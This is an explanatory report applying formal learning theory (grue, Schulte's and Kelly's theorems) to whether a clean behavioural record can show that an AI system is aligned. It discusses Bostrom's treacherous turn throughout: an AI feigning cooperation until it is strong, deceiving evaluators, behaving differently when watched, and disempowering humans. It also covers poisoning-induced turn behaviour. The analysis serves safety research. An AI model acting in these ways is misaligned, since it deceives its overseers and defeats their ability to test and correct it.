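# Formal learning theory and the problem of telling aligned AI systems from treacherous ones

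## Goodman's riddle, the treacherous turn and learning in the limit

Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of which questions an inquirer can answer from a growing record of observations, by what rule, and with what guarantee of being right. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold, who worked on language learning, arrived at its central idea independently in the 1960s. Kevin Kelly, Clark Glymour, Oliver Schulte and other philosophers of science later developed it into a general account of scientific method. Most textbook examples are about birds and gemstones, but the theory applies wherever observations arrive one after another. That includes the problem of telling aligned artificial intelligence (AI) systems from treacherous ones, which now matters a good deal to people who build and regulate AI.

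An AI system has grown more capable in steps, called capability levels and numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it has behaved well at every level so far. Its developers want to move to the next level, and someone has to predict what the system will do there. At each level an observer writes down C if the system cooperates with the people responsible for it and D if it defects, that is, acts against them. A clean record is a finite record containing only Cs. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would have a much easier job if a long enough clean record could show that the next entry will also be a C.

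No published work seems to apply the theorems of formal learning theory to this question. The results about ravens and emeralds below come from the literature, but the translation into Cs and Ds is this report's own, and readers should judge it separately.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known reason for distrusting a clean record comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which imagines some decades of ordinary progress with automation. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes or a military drone fires at innocent people. Investigators trace these accidents to errors of judgment, which smarter systems make less often. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and the data support this. A research group then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox (a closed test environment), finds that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and releases it,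 which leads to catastrophe.

In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well because it is weak. It cooperates, and does so more as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning and pursue its own values. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* ties this switch to capability thresholds. Above one threshold, a system can take by force what it previously had to get by trade. Above another, it can resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals. Below those thresholds, cooperation is the better policy for a system with almost any goals.

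Bostrom warns that a scheming AI may not be trying to preserve itself. It might accept its own termination, and even malfunction in some reassuring way, if it calculates that the engineers will then put too much trust in a successor with similar goals. A treacherous turn can also happen without any deceit beforehand. Suppose the AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it can do that only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Its behavior changes, but its goal does not. The record of Cs and Ds looks the same in all these cases.

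The philosopher John Danaher has set out the natural objection that careful testing in a constrained environment ought to reveal whether an AI is friendly. He was also uneasy about Bostrom's answer, since it seems to imply that no amount of empirical evidence could ever rule out a future turn. In a reply included in the Alignment Forum's entry *context disaster*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that implication only for evidence from the short-term consequences of outward behavior. In his example, a stranger will either give you a billion dollars on Wednesday or steal ten billion. Asking him for five-dollar bills all through Tuesday won't help you find out which, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over. Yudkowsky thinks that logs of an AI's thought processes could be real evidence if they caught the first intention to hide something, but the Cs and Ds are outward behavior.

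Statistics offers limited help. Random draws from a barrel support guarantees about further draws from the same barrel, but, as *context disaster* points out, a weak AI and a strong AI may be two different barrels. Modern statistical learning theory has the same limit. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) adapt its standard framework, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, to alignment. They represent human intentions as a collection of specific requirements and show how much independent evaluation it takes to get rigorous evidence of alignment across those requirements. They leave open when learning will carry over to requirements the system has not encountered, which a new capability level may well introduce.

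### Grue

The logical difficulty is older than AI. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. In 1955 Nelson Goodman made the problem worse with an invented color word, "grue." Choose some future time *t*. A thing is grue if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. As long as *t* lies in the future, the data support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, according to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025). But the two generalizations disagree about any emerald first examined after *t*. Goodman called this the new riddle of induction.

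The usual first objection to "grue", that its definition mentions a time, depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", blue before *t* and green afterwards. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word that needs a time in its definition, since a green thing is one that is grue before *t* and bleen afterwards. So a preference for the simpler-sounding generalization may be no more than a preference for one's own vocabulary.

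Goodman's riddle applies to AI systems if capability levels replace examination times, C replaces green and D replaces blue. "All emeralds are green" becomes the *aligned hypothesis*, A, on which the system cooperates at every capability level. "All emeralds are grue", with critical time *k*, becomes the *treacherous hypothesis*, T(*k*), on which the system cooperates below level *k* and defects from level *k* on. (T without a number is the claim that some T(*k*) is true.) A clean record up to level *n* fits A and every T(*k*) with *k* greater than *n* equally well. Bostrom's case and Goodman's have the same form, because each sets the ordinary generalization from past data against another hypothesis that fits all those data.

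The two cases differ in that Bostrom describes several mechanisms by which a system might turn on its operators once it reaches a certain strength, whereas nobody has a mechanism in mind by which emeralds would turn blue on a set date. *Context disaster* emphasizes that the reasons for suspicion about a stronger AI are substantive and do not come from general skepticism about induction. These reasons affect how probable the treacherous hypotheses are, but not which hypotheses a clean record rules out.

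Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a simple count that shows how little a record does without some help. It belongs to a family of results called No Free Lunch theorems, whose history they trace back to Hume and to Goodman's riddle. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs, and *m* inputs whose outputs one has seen. Then *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data, and at any input not yet seen, these functions divide equally among the *k* outputs. Apply this to an AI system with 20 capability levels, two possible entries at each, and a clean record for the first 12. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to continue, and exactly 128 of them have a D at level 13. An evaluator who starts by treating all complete histories as equally likely will put the chance of defection at one half, which is where she stood before she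 ran any tests. (Most of the 256 continuations go back and forth between C and D, so this is a wider set of rivals than A and the T(*k*).)

She might point to earlier AI systems that turned out fine, but the same counting argument applies to whole systems. If each earlier system's complete history is a single observation, then for every possible history of the next system, equally many hypotheses fit the evidence so far. She therefore needs some preference among hypotheses before she sees the data. Ebtekar and colleagues favor a bias toward short computer programs, where "short" is relative to the information one already has. In a similar spirit, the Scientific American essay *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* starts from the practically infinite number of functions a large language model might have learned and draws a bleak conclusion about alignment.

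Formal learning theorists accept that a finite record cannot rule out the grue hypotheses. They pick a goal and ask which rules for forming conjectures would achieve it, rather than looking for the correct bias.

### Ravens, and the bell that does not toll

The standard introduction to this way of thinking is Schulte's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, substantially revised June 2026). It begins with an ornithologist who examines one raven after another to find out whether all ravens are black.

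She could follow infinitely many policies, including a *bold* one and a *skeptical* one. Under the bold policy, she conjectures that all ravens are black as soon as she has seen one black raven, and keeps that conjecture unless she sees a nonblack one. Under the skeptical policy, she concludes only what the evidence entails, so she offers no opinion until she sees a nonblack raven, and then concludes that not all ravens are black.

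If a nonblack raven eventually appears, both policies reach the right answer and stay there. If only black ravens ever appear, the bold policy gives the right answer from the first bird on, while the skeptical policy never gives an answer. So only the bold policy gets to the truth whatever the ravens are like. This argument doesn't assume that nature is uniform. The skeptic is right that the next raven could be white after any number of black ones, but if all the ravens are black, she never answers the question she set out to answer.

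Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, gives the definitions behind the example:

- A *data stream* ε is an infinite sequence of observations, one for each stage of inquiry. Its first *n* entries are written ε|*n*.
- *Background knowledge* K is the set of data streams that are possible for all the inquirer knows.
- A *method* δ is a function from finite records to conjectures. It may also return "?", for "no opinion yet".
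- A method *converges* to hypothesis H on ε if H is correct for ε and there is a stage *n* such that δ(ε|*n*′) = H for every *n*′ ≥ *n*.
- A method is *reliable* given K if it converges to a correct hypothesis on every data stream in K.

Here, a hypothesis is correct if it is true of the data stream, which contains only what the inquirer observes. If a white raven spends its whole life where no ornithologist goes, "all ravens are black" still counts as correct. This simplification is harmless for ravens but less so for AI systems, because the inquirer records an undetected defection as a C.

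This kind of success is *convergence in the limit*, and it is easy to mistake for something stronger. Take the stream on which every raven is black. The bold method is right from the start, yet the ornithologist can never prove it, because for every number *n* there is another possible stream that begins with the same *n* black ravens and continues with a white one. The guarantee is that for every data stream there is a stage from which the method is right. One cannot turn this around. There is no single stage by which the method is right on every data stream. William James had a phrase for the situation, which Schulte likes to quote: "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. (A bell of sorts does toll if a white raven appears. A finite record can refute "all ravens are black" and can verify its negation, but not the other way round.)

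For emeralds, let K contain the all-green stream and one stream for each grue hypothesis. The counterpart of the bold method is the natural projection rule, which conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears and then switches to the grue hypothesis that fits. This rule is reliable. A "gruesome" rule, which conjectures after each green emerald that the next one will be blue, is unreliable because it never conjectures "all green", even if all emeralds are green. Schulte gets this result while treating both kinds of generalization as equally serious candidates, without calling grue ill-formed or far-fetched. The result also does not depend on vocabulary, because speakers of grue-bleen would describe the same two rules in other words and find that the same one fails.

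The translation is direct as long as A and the T(*k*) are the only possibilities. An evaluator who conjectures A on every clean record, and switches to T(*k*) when the first D appears at level *k*, follows a reliable method. An evaluator who never calls a system aligned is never wrong, but she is also never right about an aligned system. An evaluator who always expects defection at the next level is never right about an aligned system either.

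This is less comforting than it sounds, because the definition of reliability doesn't account for the harm of observing a defection or of being wrong until then. When T(*k*) is true, the bold evaluator counts as successful because she sees the defection at level *k* and corrects herself. Seeing a white raven does an ornithologist no harm, but in Bostrom's story the first D is the disaster, and there may be no one left to correct anything.

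### From Reichenbach to Schulte

The idea of justifying induction by its long-run results goes back to Hans Reichenbach. Hume had concluded that generalizations have no justification beyond habit, and the usual response, shared by John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap, was to look for an inductive logic for measuring how far given evidence supports a given theory. Schulte (2001) recounts in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, first published in 1999, that Reichenbach instead defended what he called the straight rule, estimating the long-run frequency of an outcome by its frequency so far. His "pragmatic vindication" of the rule was that if the frequency approaches a limit, the estimates approach the same limit, though he could not promise that a limit exists.

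Reichenbach's argument covered one rule for one type of problem. His student Putnam generalized it and used it against Carnap in 1963. Putnam thought a decent measure of confirmation should eventually give the true generalization, whatever it is, a degree of confirmation above one half. He criticized Carnap's measures as not the best means of converging to the truth. In a 1965 paper he took the study of convergence further and considered how many times a method changes its answer.

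Gold reached the same idea by asking how children acquire language. In his 1967 model, a learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. The learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then sticks with a right one, even if it cannot announce that it has done so. Computer scientists built a large technical literature on this idea. Kelly brought the two lines of work back to the philosophy of science in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), the source of the term "logical reliability". Schulte's 1999 paper added goals beyond reliability.

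He added them because Wesley Salmon, another of Reichenbach's students, had pointed out that a guarantee about the long run doesn't constrain the short run. In *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, Schulte illustrates this with a rule that puts the probability of heads at 1 for the first thousand tosses of a coin, however the coin lands, and then switches to Reichenbach's straight rule, so that it does exactly as well as the straight rule in the limit.

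In general, let δ be any reliable method, *e* any finite record and H any hypothesis, however implausible. Let δ′ be the method that returns H on *e* and agrees with δ on every other record. On any data stream, *e* is the record at no more than one stage, so δ′ converges wherever δ does. Schulte concludes that any conjecture on any evidence is compatible with long-run reliability.

Salmon's complaint is close to fatal for someone who has to say what the AI system will do next. Given her clean record *e*, some reliable methods return A, others return T(*n* + 1), and one returns T(1000). She has to make a decision about the next level from this record and cannot wait for the long run. Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's approach had to be supplemented with pure norms of rational belief, perhaps Bayesian ones. Schulte instead kept to means and ends but required that a method also reach the truth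 quickly and with few retractions (withdrawals of earlier conjectures). On a sample of green emeralds, a reliable method that minimizes its worst-case number of retractions can answer only "all green" or "no opinion yet".

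## What a finite record can prove or refute

That last result holds for a version of Goodman's riddle that Schulte calls the infinitely iterated riddle. In this version, the emeralds may change color at any stage, however late. An evaluator who watches an AI system grow faces the same riddle if she makes four assumptions about the system and her own position.

Each of the hypotheses A and T(*k*) is true on exactly one data stream. A is true on CCCC..., T(1) on DDDD..., T(2) on CDDD..., and in general T(*k*) on the stream with *k* − 1 Cs followed by Ds forever. (T(1) hardly counts as treacherous, since the system defects at the first opportunity, but including it is harmless, and Schulte's list likewise includes grue(1), which is plain blue.) Her background knowledge K is that exactly one of these hypotheses is true, so K contains only these streams.

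This is Schulte's list of possible streams with the colors renamed. His theorems depend only on which finite records are compatible with which hypotheses, and renaming the colors doesn't change that, so the theorems apply here without new proofs.

K is a strong assumption. In the counting example from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, a clean record of 12 levels could continue to level 20 in 256 ways. K leaves nine: the one that stays clean and the eight that switch to D at some level from 13 to 20 and stay there. Only one of the nine has a D at level 13, but this doesn't make the chance of defection at that level one in nine, because K is a list of possibilities and contains no probabilities.

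### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

A finite record *entails* a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true on every stream in K that begins with that record. It *falsifies* the hypothesis if the hypothesis is false on every such stream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry builds two further definitions on these:

- A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, on every possible stream on which it is true, some finite record entails it.
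- A hypothesis is *refutable* if, on every possible stream on which it is false, some finite record falsifies it.

The definition of verifiability covers only streams on which the hypothesis is true, and the definition of refutability covers only those on which it is false.

The aligned hypothesis, A, is refutable but not verifiable. If A is false, then some T(*k*) is true and a D appears at level *k*, which refutes A because the stream of A contains no D. But a clean record of any length *n* is compatible with T(*n* + 1), so no finite record entails A.

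Each individual T(*k*) is both verifiable and refutable. For example, the evaluator will know by level 5 whether T(5) is true. If it is true, she will see CCCCD. This rules out A and every later T(*k*), which require a C at level 5, and T(1) to T(4), which require an earlier D. If T(5) is false, she will see a D before level 5 or a C at level 5, either of which refutes it.

T, the claim that the system will turn at some level or other, is verifiable because the first D entails it. It is not refutable, because even if the system is aligned and T is false, every record the evaluator ever holds is compatible with T.

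T is the same claim as "T(1) or T(2) or T(3) or ...", and she can refute any item on that list. With a clean record through level 1,000, she has refuted a thousand treacherous hypotheses with certainty, but infinitely many remain, so she has not refuted T. The encyclopedia entry gives the general rule. If each of several hypotheses is verifiable, so is the claim that at least one of them is true, even when there are infinitely many. The claim that all of them are true is guaranteed to be verifiable only when there are finitely many. "The system does not turn at level *k*" is verifiable for each *k*, and so is "the system does not turn at any of the first million levels". A is the claim that the system does not turn at any level, which combines infinitely many hypotheses, so the rule does not guarantee that A is verifiable.

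Refutability is also stricter than falsifiability in Karl Popper's sense, which requires only that a hypothesis could conflict with some possible observation. The hypothesis "the system will turn, but not at level 1" passes Popper's test because a D at level 1 would contradict it. After a C at level 1, though, no further observation can refute it, so if the system is aligned, the hypothesis is false but will never be refuted. Someone who asks whether the fear of a treacherous turn is falsifiable may be told yes for this reason, but that answer won't help her much.

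Computer scientists arrived at the same two notions through runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor watches another program run and checks whether it satisfies some requirement. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) defines a *safety property* as one whose every violation shows up in some finite part of the run, and a *co-safety property* as one that some finite part of the run confirms whenever it holds. A is a safety property and T is a co-safety property. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that both kinds are "monitorable", meaning that from any point in the run, some finite continuation would lead to a definite verdict. For A, such a continuation always contains a D, so being monitorable does not mean that A can be confirmed.

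*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses "unverifiable" in a different sense. It takes a fixed program and a fixed alignment property and argues that no universal algorithm can certify safe behavior infallibly, completely and in a feasible amount of time. The obstacle there is computational, since in some cases no algorithm could settle the question and in others it would take an impractical amount of work. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help an evaluator who has only a clean record of a system's behavior, because that record is compatible with both an aligned system and a treacherous one.

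### The same facts as topology

Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and limits without necessarily measuring distances. *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) shows that verifiability and refutability correspond to two basic topological notions, open and closed. A data stream is a *limit point* of a hypothesis if no finite record from that stream falsifies the hypothesis, meaning that for every such record, some possible stream begins the same way and makes the hypothesis true. A hypothesis is *closed* if it is true on all its limit points, and *open* if its negation is closed.

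A hypothesis is refutable exactly when it is closed, meaning that it is true on all its limit points. If it is false on one of its limit points and that stream is the actual one, no record will ever falsify it, so it isn't refutable. Conversely, if it is true on all its limit points, then any stream on which it is false is not a limit point, so some finite record from that stream falsifies it. A hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is open, because a record entails a hypothesis exactly when it falsifies the negation.

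For the AI problem, one can place the whole space on a number line, with A at 0 and each T(*k*) at 1/*k*, so that T(1) is at 1, T(2) at 1/2 and T(3) at 1/3. From a clean record of length *n*, the evaluator can infer that the true point is below 1/*n*. If the first D appears at level *k*, she can infer that the point is exactly 1/*k*. Every treacherous point has a gap on either side, so a fine enough measurement can isolate it. Zero has no such gap, because there are treacherous points arbitrarily close to it. The all-C stream is therefore a limit point of T, although T is false there.

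| Hypothesis | True on | Verifiable? | Refutable? | In topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CCCC... only | No | Yes, by the first D | Closed, not open |
| T(*k*) | *k* − 1 Cs, then Ds forever | Yes, at level *k* | Yes, by level *k* | Open and closed |
| T | every stream in K with a D | Yes, by the first D | No | Open, not closed |

Kelly's *Topology of Science* distinguishes Hume's problem, in which a hypothesis is true but no evidence will ever verify it, from Popper's problem, in which a hypothesis is false but no evidence will ever refute it. An evaluator faces both problems when the system is aligned, Hume's for A and Popper's for T. She faces neither when the system is treacherous, because its first D verifies T and refutes A. Aligned systems, which she would be happy to deploy, are therefore the only ones whose character the record can never establish.

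### Is there a last critical level?

The trouble comes from the number of rival hypotheses, and the results differ when there are fewer. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Schulte (2001) compares three versions of the riddle.

In the *one-shot riddle* there is a single rival hypothesis with a known critical time. Suppose the evaluator knows that the system will either cooperate forever or turn at level 7. The first six observations can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict six Cs, but the seventh can. Schulte describes a cautious rule under which the evaluator withholds judgment until the critical time and then announces the answer, so she never makes a mistake. The rule is slow, which is a serious drawback if the critical time is twenty years away. He adds that this is not a problem of induction as Sextus Empiricus and Hume understood it, since a known, finite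 amount of evidence is enough.

The *finitely iterated riddle* has several possible critical times, the last of which is *m*. Each C now rules out one rival. After *m* − 1 clean levels, only A and T(*m*) are left, as in the one-shot riddle, and the observation at level *m* decides between them. The cautious rule still works if the evaluator waits for level *m*.

The infinitely iterated riddle has no *m*, and an evaluator who waits for certainty before calling a system aligned will wait forever if it is aligned. Schulte thinks the step from a finite list of critical times to an infinite one is hard to resist, because when the supposedly last time arrives, an inquirer may well start to wonder about the next one.

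An AI evaluator would therefore like to know a last critical level, and the standard story of the treacherous turn seems to offer one. A schemer that waits until it can win by force has no reason to wait once it can. If level 30 is certainly enough to overpower everyone, a system that still cooperates at level 30 isn't waiting for its chance. But both the evaluator and the system have to know that level 30 is enough, since a schemer that underestimates its own strength will wait past it. Knowing only that some level is the last critical one doesn't help the evaluator, because every T(*k*) on the infinite list is then still possible for all she knows.

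Even in the finite case, where she knows the level *m* at which the last remaining schemer would turn, she cannot prove A until she sees C at that level. The proof therefore comes too late to help developers decide whether to let the system reach level *m*.

Schulte's result on fixed deadlines covers all three versions. A reliable method can guarantee the correct answer by a deadline set in advance if and only if there is a stage by which the evidence is certain to have conclusively established one of the hypotheses. If such a stage exists, the evaluator can wait for it. If not, then at any stage *n* some possible record leaves two hypotheses open. The method fails to conjecture at least one of them on that record, and if that one is true, the method has not converged by stage *n*. The deadline is *k* in the one-shot riddle and *m* in the finitely iterated one, while the infinitely iterated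 riddle has no deadline.

A question can be certain to get an answer even if nobody can set a deadline for it. Suppose the evaluator learns from another source that the system is treacherous, but not when it will turn. This removes A from K and leaves T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on. A D is then certain to appear and will identify the true hypothesis, but unlike in the finite case, nobody can say beforehand how long that will take.

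### Schulte's equivalence theorem

With A back on the list, not even this weaker guarantee is available, and Schulte's main theorem in *Means-Ends Epistemology* spells out what goes with it. The theorem counts *errors*, stages at which a method's conjecture is false. (Withholding judgment is not an error.) It also uses the notion of *dominance*. One method dominates another with respect to errors if it makes no more errors on any possible stream and fewer on at least one, and likewise for retractions. For any set of rival hypotheses and any background knowledge, Schulte proves that the following conditions stand or fall together:

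1. The evidence is bound to establish one of the hypotheses conclusively, sooner or later.
2. Some reliable method never retracts a conjecture.
3. Some reliable method is such that no other reliable method dominates it with respect to retractions.
4. Some reliable method is such that no other reliable method dominates it with respect to errors.
5. Some reliable method makes at most a fixed, finite number of errors, whichever stream is the true one.

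In the infinitely iterated riddle, the evidence settles the question on every stream except the stream of all Cs, and that exception alone makes all five conditions fail.

Every reliable method must risk a retraction. It has to conjecture A at some point on the all-C stream, or it would never identify an aligned system correctly. Suppose it first does so after *n* clean levels. T(*n* + 1) is still possible. If it is true, the next observation is a D, and the method must retract A or stay wrong forever.

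The argument about errors is similar, but its conclusion is worse for the evaluator. Suppose a reliable method never makes more than ten errors. On the all-C stream it must eventually settle on A, say from level 50 on. It then conjectures A after each level from 50 through 60, which is eleven times. But T(61) fits all of those records, and if T(61) is true, all eleven conjectures were errors. The same construction works for any bound. So for any evaluation procedure that is sure to recognize an aligned system eventually, and for any number, there is a possible treacherous system that the procedure will wrongly call aligned at more levels than that number.

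No reliable method has the best record on errors. An evaluator who waits for six clean levels before first conjecturing A never makes more errors than one who waits for five, and she makes fewer whenever the system turns at level 6 or later. Waiting for seven levels is better still, and so on without end. But an evaluator who always waits for one more level never conjectures A, so she is not reliable. Schulte illustrates the same problem for retractions with a question from the early days of AI, whether any computer program could match human intelligence. Researchers who have failed with a long series of programs can always avoid a possible embarrassment by trying one more before they give up. If they reason like this every time and machine intelligence is in fact impossible, they will never find out.

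An evaluator can therefore delay her verdict at any single step and still reach the answer later, but she never reaches it if she keeps delaying. The theorem rules out any reliable procedure that would spare her the risk of calling a treacherous system aligned. It doesn't determine how long she should wait.

### Four assumptions

The results so far are only as good as the coding, and emeralds are better behaved than AI systems in at least four ways.

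The coding assumes that the evaluator sees a defection when it happens. In a footnote, Schulte and Juhl similarly assume that any nonwhite swan will eventually turn up in the scientist's data. A defection that is never discovered stays in the record as a C, but late discovery is less of a problem. If an auditor finds at level 9 that the system defected at level 5, the evaluator can correct the record, and she has refuted A in any case.

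Writing a single letter for each level also hides a statistical problem. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, point out that random samples are routinely logically compatible with every statistical hypothesis under consideration. Suppose that from level 5 on, a system defects on each task independently with probability one in ten thousand. It has about a 90 percent chance of completing a thousand test tasks at level 5 without defecting. If it does, the evaluator writes down C, which under the coding refutes T(5), even though T(5) is true. Genin and Kelly define a statistical counterpart of verifiability and find the one topology whose open sets are exactly the hypotheses that have it. The topological approach therefore still works for random data, but a C no longer eliminates a rival with certainty.

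The coding also assumes that inquiry continues after a defection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines deceptive alignment as ending with the AI system deliberately disempowering humans in pursuit of a goal they did not want it to have. If the first defection is of that kind, there may be nobody able to write down the D. T would still be verifiable by the definition, since the record that entails it would exist in principle, but in practice people would only ever be able to consult records containing no D.

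A system that has begun to defect must also keep defecting, so a single D identifies T(*k*) and with it the rest of the stream. If systems could return to cooperation, a D would still refute A, but it would not determine what the system does next, and K would have to include many more streams.

Finally, the coding assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. An emerald's color doesn't depend on being observed, but an AI system might act differently when watched, and researchers can build small systems that do something similar. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an evaluation team's experiment in a simple environment where a signal stood for the observer and the rewards favored a treacherous turn. No turn emerged from ordinary training, which is weak evidence about more capable systems because the environment was so simple.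 But the team easily produced turn-like behavior by poisoning the agents' training data or having them imitate examples.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states as a theorem that if a system can adapt its behavior to signs that it is being evaluated, finite behavioral testing cannot single out its underlying alignment. More tests of a kind the system can recognize generally won't fix this. Such a system could cooperate in every test at every level and defect everywhere else. Its record would be the all-C stream, so a bold evaluator would settle on A at the first level and never find out that she was wrong.

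## Which questions about an AI system can be answered in the limit

In the infinitely iterated riddle, an evaluator can't be certain of her answer or put a cap on her errors, but she can still converge to the right answer in the limit. Some other questions about an AI system can't be answered even in the limit. A theorem in Kevin Kelly's 1996 book separates the questions that can be answered this way from those that can't.

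The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem for a finite or countably infinite set of hypotheses, exactly one of which is correct on each possible data stream. ("Countably infinite" means that one can number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out.) A reliable method exists if and only if each hypothesis is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses, which is an "or" statement that is true exactly when at least one of those refutable hypotheses is true.

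### Why refutable pieces matter

One half of the proof gives the evaluator a method. Suppose every hypothesis can be divided into refutable pieces in this way. The evaluator puts all the pieces on one numbered list. After each observation, she finds the first piece that the record has not falsified and conjectures the hypothesis it belongs to. Say that piece 40 is the first true one on the list. The 39 pieces before it are false, and because each is refutable, some finite record falsifies it. Once all 39 have been falsified, she always conjectures the hypothesis that contains piece 40, since no record will ever falsify a true piece.

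The other half starts from a reliable method δ and shows that every hypothesis H is a disjunction of refutable claims. For each stage *n*, the claim "δ returns H at every stage from *n* on" is refutable, because if it is false, δ returns something else at some stage from *n* on, and anyone with the record up to that stage can check this. If H is correct, δ converges to H, so one of these claims is true. Conversely, if one of these claims is true, δ converges to H, and since a reliable method converges only to correct hypotheses, H is correct. So H is the disjunction of these claims.

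The aligned hypothesis A and each treacherous hypothesis T(*k*) are refutable. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the system is aligned, her two hypotheses are A and T. T is not refutable, but it is the disjunction of T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on, which is enough for the theorem to apply. If she lists A first, the recipe gives the bold policy of conjecturing A until a D appears. She could also list T(1) to T(5) first, then A, then the remaining treacherous hypotheses. She would then suspect the system until it had cooperated at five levels. This is also reliable, though she may have to retract once more. Under the gruesome rule, she would always expect defection at the next level. This corresponds to putting A after every T(*k*), which no numbered list can do because infinitely many items would come before A.

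The pieces in Kelly's theorem may overlap. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) proves a version in which the pieces are mutually exclusive. Each piece in this version is the conjunction of a verifiable hypothesis and a refutable one. Genin and Kelly call such a conjunction "verirefutable". It becomes refutable once the evidence has verified the first hypothesis.

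Baltag and colleagues also use a broader notion of observation, in which a property is observable if it will eventually show up when present, even if its absence can't be observed. For complete records of Cs and Ds, the two theorems agree on which questions can be answered in the limit, because a verifiable hypothesis about such records is a disjunction of claims of the form "the stream begins with this record", and each of those claims is also refutable.

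Their paper also describes a way to carry out the recipe. An inquirer ranks all possibilities by plausibility before she starts, and after each observation believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones that remain. They prove that inquirers of this type can solve every question that is solvable in the limit. However, she may have to rank finer possibilities than the question mentions, and some problems require a ranking with no most plausible member, so her beliefs taken together may be inconsistent. Neither requirement applies to A and the T(*k*), where any numbered list works as a ranking.

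### Allowing exceptions

The evaluator's background knowledge K has so far contained no stream in which a C follows a D. If a real system cooperates, defects once and then cooperates again, the record CDC refutes A and every T(*k*). She then has no hypothesis left, so she needs hypotheses that allow exceptions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with swans. It assumes that one of two hypotheses is correct: all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Every finite record is compatible with both, so neither can be refuted. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, for example, the swans of either color could be the exceptions. The policy that worked for ravens, keeping a hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it, therefore fails here. An ornithologist who starts with "all but finitely many are white" will keep it forever, even if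 she never sees another white swan, because she can explain away each black one as an exception.

She does better with a threshold rule, starting with either hypothesis and switching to the other whenever more than 70 percent of the swans observed so far have the other color. This rule is reliable. If all but finitely many swans are black, the share of black swans observed approaches 100 percent, so from some point on she always conjectures "black". The 70 percent figure is arbitrary, and the entry presents the rule as one of many.

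For an AI system, the corresponding hypotheses are that it defects at only finitely many levels ("basically cooperative") and that it cooperates at only finitely many levels ("basically defecting"). Kelly's theorem applies because "basically cooperative" is the disjunction of "no defections", "at most one defection", "at most two defections" and so on, and each of these claims is refutable. A fourth defection, for example, would falsify "at most three". These claims overlap, but replacing each "at most" with "exactly" gives the mutually exclusive pieces of Baltag and colleagues. "Exactly three" is the conjunction of "at least three", which is verifiable, and "at most three", which is refutable.

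Suppose the evaluator's list runs "no Ds", "no Cs", "at most one D", "at most one C", and so on. The recipe from the proof then amounts to a majority vote, because the first piece that her record has not falsified limits whichever letter has appeared less often. She conjectures that the system is basically cooperative if she has seen at least as many Cs as Ds, and basically defecting otherwise.

Reliable rules can respond at very different speeds. Suppose a system cooperates at its first 30 levels and defects at every level after that. An evaluator who starts with "basically cooperative" and follows the 70 percent rule changes her mind at the 71st defection, at level 101. With the majority vote she changes it at level 61, and if she goes by the latest entry, at level 31. The latest-entry rule is also reliable in this problem, because one of the letters must eventually stop appearing, but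 a single D in a long good record reverses her verdict.

No record can refute a developer's claim that a system is basically cooperative unless he also limits the number of exceptions. If he allows at most three, a fourth will refute the claim. He may then raise the limit to ten, but everyone can see that he has raised it. The encyclopedia entry compares this to Imre Lakatos's account of science, in which researchers add auxiliary hypotheses to a general paradigm to get testable claims.

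### Finitely or infinitely many defections

The swan problem still relies on the strong assumption that one of the two colors eventually stops appearing. This excludes a system that alternates forever between cooperating and defecting, or one that defects at levels 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without end. Suppose the evaluator drops the assumption, lets K contain every infinite sequence of Cs and Ds, and asks whether the system defects finitely or infinitely often.

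No method can settle this. The proof uses an imaginary adversary who knows the method and writes the data stream one letter at a time. Whenever the method's current conjecture is "finitely often", the adversary writes a D next. Otherwise the adversary writes a C. There are two ways this can go:

- The method returns "finitely often" at infinitely many stages. The stream then contains infinitely many Ds, so the correct answer is "infinitely often", and the method never settles on it.
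- The method returns "finitely often" at only finitely many stages. The stream then contains finitely many Ds, so the correct answer is "finitely often", and from some stage on the method never gives it.

Either way, the method fails to converge to the correct answer on a stream that K allows. The argument doesn't depend on how the method works, so it applies to any rule that maps records to conjectures, including uncomputable ones.

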